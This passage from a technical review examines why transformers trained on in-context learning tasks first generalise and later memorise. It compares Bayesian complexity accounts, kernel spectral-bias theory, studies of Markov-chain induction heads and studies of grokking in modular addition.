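Here $\Delta L$ is how much higher the generalising solution's loss is than the memorising solution's, and $K$ is the complexity of each solution. To estimate $K$, the team wrote each solution as a short program, added any data it needed, such as the table of training tasks, and compressed the result with four standard tools. They took the smallest file size, in bits, as the estimate.

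The power $1-\alpha$ accounts for neural networks learning less from each sample than an ideal Bayesian learner would. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the reducible loss shrinks as $N^{-\alpha}$. Its sum over training is proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which they use as the effective number of samples. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence. The parameter $\beta$ converts program length into difficulty for a transformer, and $\gamma$ sets the overall weight of the evidence.

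The team fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately for each combination of task, network width, context length and dimension. Each fit covered 11 training runs with 4 to 4,096 tasks and used 80% of the combinations of number of tasks and training time, leaving the rest for testing. Across 72 fits, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions on linear regression. Its average agreement with their predictions was 0.92 on classification, and its average rank correlation with them was 0.97 on balls and urns.

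The probability the formula gives to the memorising solution also closely matched a separate measure of how near the network was to each solution, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. The fit is impressive for so few parameters, particularly since it was also good on held-out conditions. But those conditions came from the same grid as the rest, so they mostly test whether the formula can interpolate between conditions it was fitted to.

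A more demanding test is the time to transience, the training step $N^*$ at which the network is halfway between the two solutions. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a numerator of 100 and a denominator of 0.1 give an $N^*$ of 1 million steps. Halving the loss gap reduces the denominator to 0.05 and raises $N^*$ to 4 million. In the free-energy example, halving the gap from 0.01 to 0.005 only slightly more than doubles the crossover, from about 117,000 samples to about 248,000. Adding tasks both shrinks the gap and lengthens the table that the memorising program needs, so $N^*$ should grow faster than the number of tasks.

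On the balls and urns task, the team trained networks for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million steps with 512 urns to reach the crossover, compared with 100,000 steps for the smaller sets. In those two longest runs, the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicted.

The turning points in regression follow a different pattern. Raventós and colleagues found that the turning point came later with more tasks, but less than proportionally, and in the networks of Carroll and colleagues, eight times as many tasks delayed it less than sixfold. The two results can both be right, because the turning point marks when a network starts to leave the general solution and $N^*$ marks when it is halfway to the other one. But the formula does not cover turning points. Since $\Delta L$ is positive, $\eta$ can only rise during training, so the formula describes the move away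 from generalising but not the approach to it, which is why the team excludes the earliest checkpoints.

### Program length and effective parameters

Both explanations rely on complexity, but Carroll and colleagues measure it with the local learning coefficient, and Wurgaft and colleagues with program length. The local learning coefficient belongs to a particular set of trained weights. It reflects how a transformer carries out a computation, but researchers can measure it only in a network that has learned the solution. Because no network reaches dMMSE above the threshold, the complexity of dMMSE there is unknown, so Carroll and colleagues make only qualitative predictions. Program length is available for any solution before training begins, which makes the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues quantitative.

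The drawback is that a short program may be hard for a transformer to implement. Ridge regression needs a matrix inverse, which takes only one line of code because it calls a software library that the team left out of the compressed file. The measure clearly failed in classification with 16-dimensional items, where a program that copies a label and one that stores a few labels had about the same length, yet the transformers showed a strong bias toward storing. The team corrected this by multiplying the length of the copying program by five in those three conditions. This improved the fit, but only because they had adjusted the measure to match the outcome.

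The two measures also differ in how complexity depends on the number of tasks. A table of random task vectors hardly compresses, so going from 32 to 128 tasks makes it about four times as long. Over the same range, the estimated local learning coefficient of the trained networks stayed roughly level. Either the networks weren't storing the tasks as fully as dMMSE requires, or transformers can store additional tasks with less added complexity than a table can. The parameter $\beta$ can account for part of this difference, since a value below 1 makes each additional bit count for less.

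In the fits, $\beta$ fell as the MLPs became wider. Wurgaft and colleagues take this as a sign that larger networks penalise complexity less and therefore memorise more. Wider networks did memorise more, but $\beta$ is fitted to that behaviour, so its fall restates the observation in the model's terms without explaining it.

### From Bayesian preference to gradient descent

A Bayesian learner compares all possible weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. No one has proved that this path visits solutions in the order given by the posterior. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they are using the Bayesian result as a guide to a principle of training that nobody has yet worked out.

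The threshold is the clearest mismatch. For any finite number of tasks, dMMSE has the lower loss, so with enough data the posterior must eventually prefer it. Yet with 362 or more tasks, the two-layer networks stayed with ridge. Carroll and colleagues consider several reasons:

- The network may be too small to implement dMMSE well enough to beat ridge. Larger versions did have slightly higher thresholds.
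- Training may have been too short. On the other hand, networks near the threshold reached their lowest error on new tasks long before the end.
- The network may lose its ability to change. The general fall in complexity estimates came at roughly the time when networks near the threshold would have had to leave ridge, and earlier work on a similar network had found many weights collapsing towards zero during such a fall.

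The learning rate stayed constant for the last 100,000 steps, so a decaying rate can't be the reason in this case, although it could have stopped the networks of Raventós and colleagues from changing.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that the threshold is real. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the network moved closer to ridge throughout training, but it moved closer to dMMSE even faster. They call this a refutation of the claim that such networks only become more like ridge, but the result is weaker than that, because the original claim was about the distance from ridge, which did keep shrinking. The runs do show that a network can be slowly specialising while its performance on new tasks is still improving. The long runs on balls and urns also show that generalisation which seems permanent after 100,000 steps can disappear later. These results make undertraining a more plausible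 reason for the threshold, at least in some settings.

The change is also much more gradual in transformers than in the free-energy example, where the posterior goes from favouring ridge by about 150 to 1 to favouring dMMSE by the same margin within about 1,100 samples, or 1% of the number it took to reach the transition. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed $\alpha$ from their formula, it predicted memorisation far too early, so the good fit depends on this correction for how inefficiently networks learn.

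The training procedure also matters, although it plays no part in the posterior. With a constant learning rate, networks often stopped partway to the memorising solution. Lowering the rate during training could take them further, but in one regression setting this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000. Gibson and colleagues also shifted the threshold in the Markov-chain networks by scaling down one part of the gradient. That doesn't change the data, the loss or the set of possible networks, so the posterior stays the same unless learning speeds somehow count as part of the prior.

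The trade-off also doesn't explain grokking, in which the network ends up with a *simpler* solution at the same training loss. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms they dropped from the free energy might allow such a transition, but they haven't tested this.

The trade-off summarizes well when each solution prevails on these tasks, and it correctly ties the timing to the number of tasks. But it is incomplete as a causal explanation. Simple solutions may come first because gradient descent finds them faster. Complexity would then matter through its effect on learning speed, which Nguyen and Reddy's theory describes directly.

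### What a match in behaviour leaves open

If a network's predictions match ridge regression at one checkpoint and dMMSE at a later one, its behaviour on those inputs has changed. Researchers can use this to predict how the network will do on new tasks without looking inside it, but it's much weaker evidence about the network's circuits.

A network whose output is 70% ridge and 30% dMMSE might contain two circuits that each compute one prediction, with the results added together. Or it might contain one circuit that is gradually changing from the first computation to the second, as the first layer of the two-layer Omniglot network did. The mixture formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would fit both equally well, and they state that they do not explain how a transformer weighs the two solutions or stores them.

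Researchers' measurements can also overstate how closely a network matches an ideal predictor. Relative distance places each network on a line between the two ideal predictors, even if its predictions lie well off that line. In long contexts the two predictors nearly agree on training tasks, so a network can match both there whatever method it uses. Researchers also fitted the formula only to sequences from training tasks. They have not tested how well its mixture describes predictions on new tasks, where the two solutions differ most.

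In one regression experiment, Raventós and colleagues did compare the weights themselves, by averaging those of two trained networks in different proportions. When they averaged a network trained on many tasks with one trained on unlimited tasks, the loss stayed low at every proportion, but it rose steeply when the first network had been trained on fewer than about 8,000 tasks. This suggests that the two kinds of final network differ internally, though it doesn't identify any circuit. Because the experiment compares separate runs, it also can't show what happens to the ridge solution when a single network moves away from it.

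To find that out, researchers would need to ablate components at checkpoints before and after the turning point, and swap weights between those checkpoints. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues used ablations to trace a different circuit for each kind of behaviour. Regression may also involve a different circuit for each behaviour, but the order in which the behaviours appear can't establish this, because *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* reports that even models with fixed features approach ridge first and dMMSE later.

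## Transience in models that cannot form circuits

In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon studied the same regression task, where ridge regression is the general method and dMMSE is ideal recall of the training tasks. In their models, training adjusts only the weights of a final sum, so no part can take on a new function and no induction circuit or other circuit can form. Their theory still predicts that such a model will approach ridge regression first and dMMSE later, and they observed this in experiments with random-feature networks.

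### Kernel regression and spectral bias

Kernel regression predicts by similarity. A fixed function $K(z,z')$, the kernel, scores how alike two inputs are, and the prediction for a new input $z$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the $n$ training inputs:

$$\hat f(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(z,z_i),\qquad \alpha=(\mathbf K+\delta I)^{-1}\mathbf y.$$

The matrix $\mathbf K$ holds the similarities between the training inputs, $\mathbf y$ lists their targets, and $\delta$ is a penalty that limits how closely the model fits noise. Fitting this model amounts to turning each input into a long list of fixed features and training one linear layer on them. *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* (2021) contrasts this with ordinary neural networks, which learn their features during training.

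Here each input is a whole context, with the $L$ example pairs and the query joined into one vector. For seven pairs in five dimensions, the vector has 47 numbers. The kernels in the theory depend only on the lengths of two such vectors and their inner product, so they have no attention and cannot move information between positions.

What the model learns first depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction $\phi$ is a function that the kernel only rescales: averaging $K(z,z')\phi(z')$ over the data gives $\lambda\phi(z)$, where the number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Write the target function as a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients $v_i$. After $n$ examples, the model's average prediction is then approximately

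$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta}\,v_i\,\phi_i(z),$$

where the threshold $\zeta$ falls as $n$ grows. If $\zeta$ is 0.01, the model has learned 99% of a component with eigenvalue 1, half of a component with eigenvalue 0.01, and 1% of a component with eigenvalue 0.0001. More data brings in the later components without shrinking the earlier ones. Researchers call this ordering spectral bias. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a matching result for the training of neural networks, in which each eigenfunction of a related kernel has its own rate of convergence, set by its eigenvalue.

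For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon consider, the eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the entries of the context, and lower-degree polynomials have larger eigenvalues. They haven't proved this in general, but the approximation closely matched the eigenvalues they computed numerically for four kernels.

### Three phases of learning

Every training context comes from one of the training tasks, so the kernel's target is always dMMSE, which it learns piece by piece.

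In the first phase, it learns the degree-one piece, which applies the average training task to the query and ignores the examples.

The second phase adds a term built from the sum

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i\,x_i,$$

multiplied by the query. Each product contains a target, an input and the query, so the term has degree three. It works because $y_i = w\cdot x_i$ plus noise. If each coordinate of $x_i$ has variance $1/d$, then $y_i x_i$ equals $w/d$ on average, and $S$ averages $Lw/d$, which points in the direction of the true task. In any one context $S$ also scatters around that average, which makes its mean squared length larger by a factor of $(L+d+1)/L$. The best linear estimate compensates by shrinking. If the training tasks average zero and the targets contain no noise, the estimated task is on average

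$$\frac{L}{L+d+1}\,w.$$

With $L=16$ and $d=8$, the factor is 16/25, so the average estimate has the right direction but only 64% of the right length. With 96 examples in three dimensions, the factor is 0.96.

In the third phase, the kernel learns terms of degree five and higher, which depend on the particular training tasks and pull the estimate towards the nearest of them. Error on the training tasks falls throughout. Error on new tasks reaches its minimum at the end of the second phase and then rises.

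The computation needed for exact kernel regression grows quickly with the size of the dataset, because it requires solving a system as large as the dataset. Turnbull and Simon fitted up to 50,000 contexts from 16 tasks, which was too few to reach the third phase. The rise in that phase is therefore a prediction, which they calculated out to a trillion contexts. They also rescaled the inputs in each context in a way that makes ridge regression exactly a degree-three polynomial, which is a favourable case for the theory.

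### Why ridge regression is roughly a truncation of dMMSE

The earlier example with two training slopes, 1 and −1, shows the idea in one dimension. If every input is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25, the dMMSE estimate works out as $\tanh(4S)$, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 1 and −1. Suppose a learner can only fit straight lines through the origin. The line that best predicts the training slope after $k$ pairs is

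$$\hat w=\frac{S}{k+0.25},$$

which is exactly ridge regression. This learner has only ever seen the slopes 1 and −1, yet given four noiseless pairs from a slope of 0.4 it estimates 0.38, while dMMSE gives 1.00. The bend in the curve is what encodes the fact that only two slopes exist, and a straight line can't represent it.

The line is ridge regression because the best linear estimate depends only on the mean and variance of the training tasks, which here are 0 and 1, the same as in the Gaussian prior that ridge regression assumes. Turnbull and Simon prove a general version of this result. The two ideal predictors, dMMSE and ridge regression, both apply Bayes' rule with the same noise model and differ only in their prior over tasks. Replacing the finite set of training tasks with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance therefore turns dMMSE into ridge regression with that mean and covariance.

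The rest of dMMSE therefore depends on the higher cumulants of the training tasks. Cumulants are a series of statistics whose first two members are the mean and the covariance. The third measures asymmetry, and the fourth, which the paper calls kurtosis, measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. For a Gaussian, all cumulants after the second are zero. In the kernel's polynomials, the third cumulant first appears in full at degree five and the fourth at degree seven.

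Cutting off the cumulants gives ridge regression exactly, apart from differences between the sample and true mean and covariance. The polynomial cut off at degree three only approximates it, because ridge regression contains a matrix inverse that no finite polynomial reproduces in general. With $L=16$ and $d=8$, adding a degree-five term would raise the factor from 0.64 to 0.85. But other degree-five terms encode the asymmetry of the training tasks, so unless the tasks are symmetric, a kernel can't learn the rest of ridge regression without starting to memorise. The transformers in earlier experiments came very close to ridge regression before memorising. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that feature-learning networks often learn the useful degree-five term early when the tasks have little asymmetry.

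The same reasoning gives a new explanation for the effect of task diversity. The higher cumulants of a random sample of $M$ Gaussian tasks shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt M$, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves the non-Gaussian structure left to memorise. When Turnbull and Simon varied the number of tasks from 1 to 1,024, random-feature networks followed dMMSE up to about 4 tasks and got close to ridge regression by about 64. However, Turnbull and Simon stopped each run once its error on new tasks was near the predicted degree-three optimum. The sweep therefore measures generalisation only at that point and can't show whether it would have lasted with more training.

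### Networks with random features

Each point on a kernel regression curve is a separate fit to a larger dataset than the last, so a rise and fall in the curve doesn't happen within one training run. A rise and fall within one run can occur in a random-feature network, which has two layers. The first keeps its random initial weights while gradient descent trains the second.

Turnbull and Simon trained such networks, each with 8,192 features, on 8 tasks in four dimensions, using five pairs per context and about 3.4 billion contexts. Between roughly 100,000 and 1 million contexts, as the networks learned the degree-three term, their error on new tasks dropped below that of dMMSE. The error was lowest once they had fully learned that term. After about 10 million contexts, they began to learn degree-five structure, and the error climbed back towards that of dMMSE.

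The degree-three term stayed in the sum, and performance on new tasks got worse because the networks added other terms. This is closest to suppression among the three meanings of "disappear".

Turnbull and Simon chose the fixed features to match a kernel designed for this task. The kernel makes every prediction linear in the query and leaves out polynomials of even degree. They expect general-purpose kernels to behave the same way given far more data. Even with the specially designed kernel, the degree-three term recovers only about half the length of a new task when there are five pairs in four dimensions, so the best checkpoint still performs worse than ridge regression.

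Another run used only four training tasks in three dimensions. Turnbull and Simon adjusted the tasks to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 96 pairs per context, the network began to fit the degree-three term after about 1 million contexts and then predicted new tasks almost perfectly. It had not memorised the four tasks after more than 800 million contexts, though according to the theory it eventually would.

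Four tasks can therefore be enough if their mean and covariance are right. But this is a single run, and the long contexts helped by bringing the factor $L/(L+d+1)$ close to 1 and, in the theory, by shrinking the coefficients of the memorising terms.

### Transformers and the fourth cumulant

A transformer does learn features, so it could memorise in some entirely different way. To check, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers for 300,000 steps on 256 tasks in eight dimensions, with 16 pairs per context. Every set of tasks had zero mean and the same covariance, but the sets differed in their higher cumulants:

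| Set of 256 tasks | Size of fourth cumulant | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random draws | 5.2–5.7 | approaches ridge, then memorises first |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant reduced | 2.4 | approaches ridge, memorises later |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant removed | at most 0.002 | stays near ridge throughout the run |

In the symmetric sets, every task $w$ comes with its opposite $-w$, so all the odd cumulants vanish. The procedure that built these sets also lowered the sixth cumulant. The difference between the first and last rows therefore can't be due to the fourth cumulant alone. The two symmetric sets make a cleaner comparison, and their order still matches the theory's prediction.

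This is the strongest evidence that the account applies beyond kernels. It also counts against explanations that rely only on the number of tasks. The two symmetric sets need tables of the same length, so the program-length measure of Wurgaft and colleagues can't by itself explain why one delays memorisation for longer. The loss gap in their formula could still explain it, if the fourth cumulant affects how much a network gains by memorising.

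Other studies have found a similar order in networks that learn features. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that, early in training, networks do well on artificial data that match only the low-order statistics of the training set, and that they later lose this ability. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports that transformers trained on natural language learn interactions among smaller groups of tokens before interactions among larger ones.

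### A second account without circuits

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, reach a similar conclusion by counting parameters. Their task is the balls and urns task with $D$ topics in place of the urns and words in place of the colours. The general method belongs to a family of linear rules with $K^2$ parameters, where $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. Recalling the topics takes about $DK$ parameters. Estimating $p$ parameters from $m$ words of training text gives an excess loss of about $p/(2m)$, so the family with fewer parameters becomes useful after less training text.

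With 32 words and 512 topics, the counts are 1,024 and about 16,000. The general method should therefore appear first and give way once the training text contains more than about 16,000 words. Cagnetta and Christensen varied the vocabulary and the number of topics, and one-layer transformers followed both scales with no fitted parameters. They conclude that transience is inevitable as the data grow, unless something such as regularisation constrains the model. But their curves compare networks trained on datasets of different sizes, and they leave the dynamics within a single run to future work.

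### Accumulation or replacement

A rise and fall in performance on new tasks is not, on its own, evidence that a network formed a generalising circuit and then lost it. The random-feature networks also generalise at one checkpoint and memorise at a later one, and they do this by adding terms to a sum.

Circuits can still be lost. In the image–label task of Singh and colleagues, the first-layer heads changed role while the second layer stayed in use, and weight swaps and ablations linked that change to the loss of in-context learning. A model with fixed features can't produce this result, because the features themselves changed. Such a model also can't easily explain why a partly trained second layer helped in-context learning to form, because when gradient descent trains only a linear layer on a squared error, each eigenfunction component develops at its own rate, independently of the others.

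The Markov-chain networks of Gibson and colleagues provide further evidence of replacement. The second layer showed the attention pattern of an induction head while the networks generalised, but not once they memorised. In a simplified model, Gibson and colleagues also found that the memorising type of circuit can generalise under some architectures, so different circuits can produce the same behaviour.

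Turnbull and Simon analyse only one task, linear regression with Gaussian inputs. They believe that in other settings, too, generalising solutions are low-degree parts of memorising ones, but they don't try to show this, and they leave natural language to future work. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) gives a more general reason for caution, noting that the fixed expansion behind this kind of polynomial analysis breaks down early when a network learns features.

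Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) made the most relevant internal measurement so far for regression in transformers, in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. They trained three-block transformers until the networks had generalised and then memorised their training tasks. For each component, they found the directions in its weights that most affect the output and discarded the rest. Doing this to the MLP in the second block improved predictions on new tasks and worsened them on the training tasks. It closed about half the gap to the best earlier checkpoint, without retraining. Doing it to any other component worsened predictions on both sets of tasks.

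Some of the general method therefore survived in the final weights, obscured by memorised content. This is consistent with the accumulation account, but also with a separate generalising circuit that stayed in place while the MLP learned the tasks. The half that didn't come back may be gone, or the procedure may be too crude to recover it.

Testing whether training adds terms to the early solution or converts the components that compute it requires examining the network's internals. Decomposing its predictions into polynomials isn't enough, because the degree-three term is part of dMMSE and will appear in any network that ends near dMMSE, whatever computes it. At the checkpoint with the lowest error on new tasks, researchers could use ablations to find the components that produce the degree-three estimate, then replace their weights with those of the same components from a late checkpoint.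 If training only added terms, the early network should still predict like ridge regression. If training converted the components, the network should fail on new tasks, as the Omniglot networks lost in-context learning when their first layer changed. It could also fail because the parts of a network change together during training and no longer fit when separated. Making the same swap between two checkpoints that both generalise would show how much damage this mismatch causes by itself.

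## Early shortcuts replaced by better methods

In image labelling and regression, the early method works on new tasks and the late one relies on memory, but on other tasks the late method is better. Transformers trained on Markov chains count single states before they learn to count pairs of states, which gives better predictions. Networks trained on modular addition memorise their examples before they learn to add. In both cases, the early method is a shortcut that lowers the loss quickly. It may help or hinder the network in learning the better method, or simply come before it.

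### Counting states and counting pairs

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose a chain with two states has produced

A B A B A A B A B A → ?

Unigram statistics are the frequencies of single states. Six of the ten states are A, so a unigram predictor gives A a probability of about 60%. Bigram statistics are the frequencies of pairs. Of the five states that came directly after an A, four were B and one was A. If every set of transition probabilities was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate adds one to each count:

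$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where $c_{ij}$ is how often state $j$ followed state $i$, $N_i$ is the number of transitions out of $i$, and $k$ is the number of states. B therefore gets 5/7, or 71%, and the two predictors favour different states.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of 100 states. Each sequence came from a new random chain, so the networks had no fixed set of chains to memorise. At first the networks gave every state the same probability. The loss then fell to the level of unigram prediction and hardly improved for a long time, until a second rapid drop brought it close to the lowest possible value. The networks' predictions were close to those of the unigram method during the plateau, then moved towards those of the bigram method at the second drop.

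The final mechanism is an induction circuit. In its second layer, the last state attends equally to every state that followed an earlier copy of it, and averaging these states gives the bigram frequency as output. In the example, the final A attends to the five states that came after the other As. A one-layer transformer never got past the unigram level, even with eight times as much training.

At the start of training, attention was spread evenly over the sequence in both layers, and by the end it had narrowed to the induction pattern. This suggests that the network converted its early mechanism instead of building a new one beside it, but the evidence comes from attention patterns, not ablations or weight swaps.

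### Does the unigram stage cause a delay?

To find out whether the shortcut slows learning, Edelman and colleagues changed the data so that the shortcut no longer worked. For example, a two-state chain with a 90% chance of staying in whichever state it is in spends half its time in each. Unigram counts then predict the next state no better than guessing, while the last state predicts it well. Transformers trained mostly on balanced chains like this learned much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original mix of chains.

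This is suggestive, but neighbouring states are also more strongly correlated, on average, in balanced chains. In a two-state chain, the correlation between neighbouring states equals the probability of going from A to A minus that of going from B to A. If the two probabilities are independent and uniform, the squared correlation averages 1/6. If they add up to one, as in perfectly balanced chains, it averages 1/3. The stronger correlation could speed up learning by itself, so Edelman and colleagues conclude only that the unigram solution "may delay" the bigram one. A cleaner test would keep the original data and add a ready-made unigram prediction to the network's output, leaving only the bigram part to learn.

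Their simplified model gives a reason to expect a delay. One set of numbers in it determines how far back the first layer looks, and another determines how the second layer matches states. From a uniform start, the first gradient step improves the matching but pushes the first layer mainly towards the current position, which favours unigrams. The gradient favours looking one step back only after the matching has begun to work. On balanced chains, the strong initial push towards the current position disappears. But in training, the simplified model spent little or no time at the unigram stage, so it doesn't reproduce the plateau seen in transformers.

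In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) offer a more direct explanation of the plateaus. They studied sequences in which each state depends on several earlier ones, and found weights with which a two-layer transformer carries out each simpler counting method. They proved that the gradient at these weights vanishes as the sequences and the weights grow. For example, when a network predicts as well as possible from the last state alone, its errors average to zero for each value of that state. The heads that could look further back are switched off, so the gradient also depends only on that state, and the errors cancel.

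This explains why training stalls at a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the network would have reached the better method sooner by another route. The shortcut does seem to help in one way. When Varre and colleagues trained a network on sequences in which each state depends on the previous two, both first-layer heads attended one step back during the bigram plateau. One head then shifted to two steps back while the other stayed. The final method needs both attention patterns, and the network had already learned one of them during the plateau.

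Earlier studies cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found a related order in language models, which learn bigrams before induction heads emerge. But those bigrams are largely fixed statistics of the training text rather than counts taken from the context.

### Four algorithms on the same chains

If the training sequences come from a limited set of chains, a network can also memorise the chains, as in the experiments of Gibson and colleagues. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten states each. They describe the networks' behaviour with four algorithms:

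| | Evidence from single states | Evidence from pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the training chains | unigram retrieval | bigram retrieval |
| Use only the current sequence | unigram inference | bigram inference |

The inference algorithms are the two ways of counting described above. Like dMMSE in regression, the retrieval algorithms take a weighted average over the training tasks, here the chains' transition probabilities $T_n$. If all $N$ chains are equally common,

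$$P(j \mid i) \propto \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_n\,T_n(i,j).$$

In bigram retrieval, the weight $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the product of chain $n$'s probabilities for every transition in the sequence. In unigram retrieval, it is the product of the long-run frequencies with which chain $n$ visits each state in the sequence. Unigram retrieval therefore identifies the chain from state frequencies but still uses the last state to make its prediction.

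Two tests distinguish the algorithms. Shuffling a sequence preserves the state frequencies but breaks up the pairs of adjacent states, so it should greatly change the predictions only if the network uses bigrams. Park and colleagues tested for retrieval by giving the network a sequence from an unfamiliar chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of new chains.

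They also fitted each checkpoint's predictions as a weighted mixture of the four algorithms. With 64 training chains, unigram inference came first and bigram inference replaced it. After about 1,000 steps, bigram retrieval gradually replaced bigram inference because it predicts the training chains better, although it does worse on new ones. The same method can replace a shortcut and later be replaced by memorisation, just as recall replaces ridge regression when accuracy starts to outweigh simplicity. The networks of Edelman and colleagues keep using bigram inference because they have no fixed set of chains to recall.

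The mixture is more than a flexible curve fit, because Park and colleagues chose the weights using only sequences from the training chains, and these weights also predicted how the error on new chains would fall and rise during training. They also found what they call preliminary evidence inside the network. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from MLP neurons once the network had returned to retrieval, but not while it used bigram inference. This evidence doesn't show what happened to the attention heads that had counted pairs.

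The order of the algorithms isn't fixed. With 128 chains and learned position embeddings, unigram retrieval dominated for a long time before either bigram algorithm appeared. Networks end with retrieval when trained on few chains and with inference when trained on many. When the network was made four times as wide, bigram inference needed 1,024 chains to appear, sixteen times as many as before. Park and colleagues infer that wider networks learn the retrieval algorithms relatively faster, which would fit the race between memorising and copying that Nguyen and Reddy described.

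Changing only the context length can also change which algorithm dominates, sometimes abruptly. Ten states allow 100 transitions, so most bigram counts in a short context are zero or close to it. A longer context makes these counts much more reliable.

A shortcut seems to appear only if it lowers the loss and is easier to learn than the better method. In Edelman and colleagues' experiment, the unigram plateau largely disappeared when single-state frequencies were useless. When Park and colleagues used tokens that each encoded a whole transition, the network could count pairs without a complicated attention head, and the unigram-retrieval stage disappeared.

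### Grokking in modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 is 37 with a modulus of 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest. The model soon fitted the training pairs perfectly but did badly on the others. In an example of grokking, test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

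The final network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the sine and cosine of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Its attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs using identities such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y,$$

with $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$.

Finally, the output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of the values $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.

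Each cosine equals 1 at the right answer, but with a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. At $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, nearly a full turn. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

Interventions confirm that the network relies on this method. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

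### How the two mechanisms overlap

While the network is switching from memorisation to the trigonometric circuit, its ordinary training loss can't show how much each mechanism contributes. Nanda and colleagues therefore defined two more losses. For the restricted loss, they keep only the five key frequencies in the output and measure how well the trigonometric circuit does alone. For the excluded loss, they remove them and measure how well the network still does on its training pairs. The excluded loss mostly reflects memorisation, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies and lose little when five are missing.

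| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

For about 8,000 epochs, the trigonometric circuit grows while the network's performance on unseen pairs hardly changes. The circuit gradually takes over from the memorised answers on the training pairs. Performance on unseen pairs improves suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution.

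*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) also reports useful structure that formed before it affected behaviour. The networks had one hidden layer and were trained with a different update rule on addition modulo 31. At regular intervals, the researchers fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features, using only the training pairs, and did not put it into the network. In all 20 runs, this layer reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network itself did. At least in these networks, the hidden features were good enough for accurate predictions well before the network's own output layer could produce them.

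Barez and colleagues note that such measures are limited because researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The key frequencies, for example, are those of the final network. If an earlier circuit also computed the addition but used frequencies that the network later dropped, it would not show up in the restricted loss, and it would look like memorisation in the excluded loss.

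### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

Both mechanisms answer the training pairs correctly, so something else must favour the general one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the general mechanism is favoured for its efficiency, meaning how large an output a circuit produces for a given size of weights. Even when every answer is right, the network can lower its loss by becoming more confident. This takes larger outputs and usually larger weights, while weight decay pushes the weights to be smaller.

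Suppose the memorising circuit uses 4 units of squared weights for each unit of output, and the general circuit uses 1. In a two-layer network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by $\sqrt2$ doubles both the output and the squared weights, so the ratio between them stays the same. Moving one unit of output from the memorising circuit to the general one therefore lowers the total squared weights by 3 and leaves the training predictions unchanged. Because weight decay penalises squared weights, training continues to favour the general circuit long after training accuracy has reached 100%.

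Efficiency explains why the general circuit eventually replaces memorisation, but the circuit must also be slower to learn for this to happen late. Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a small simulation with both properties. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never took over, and when they made it as quick to learn as memorisation, it took over without delay.

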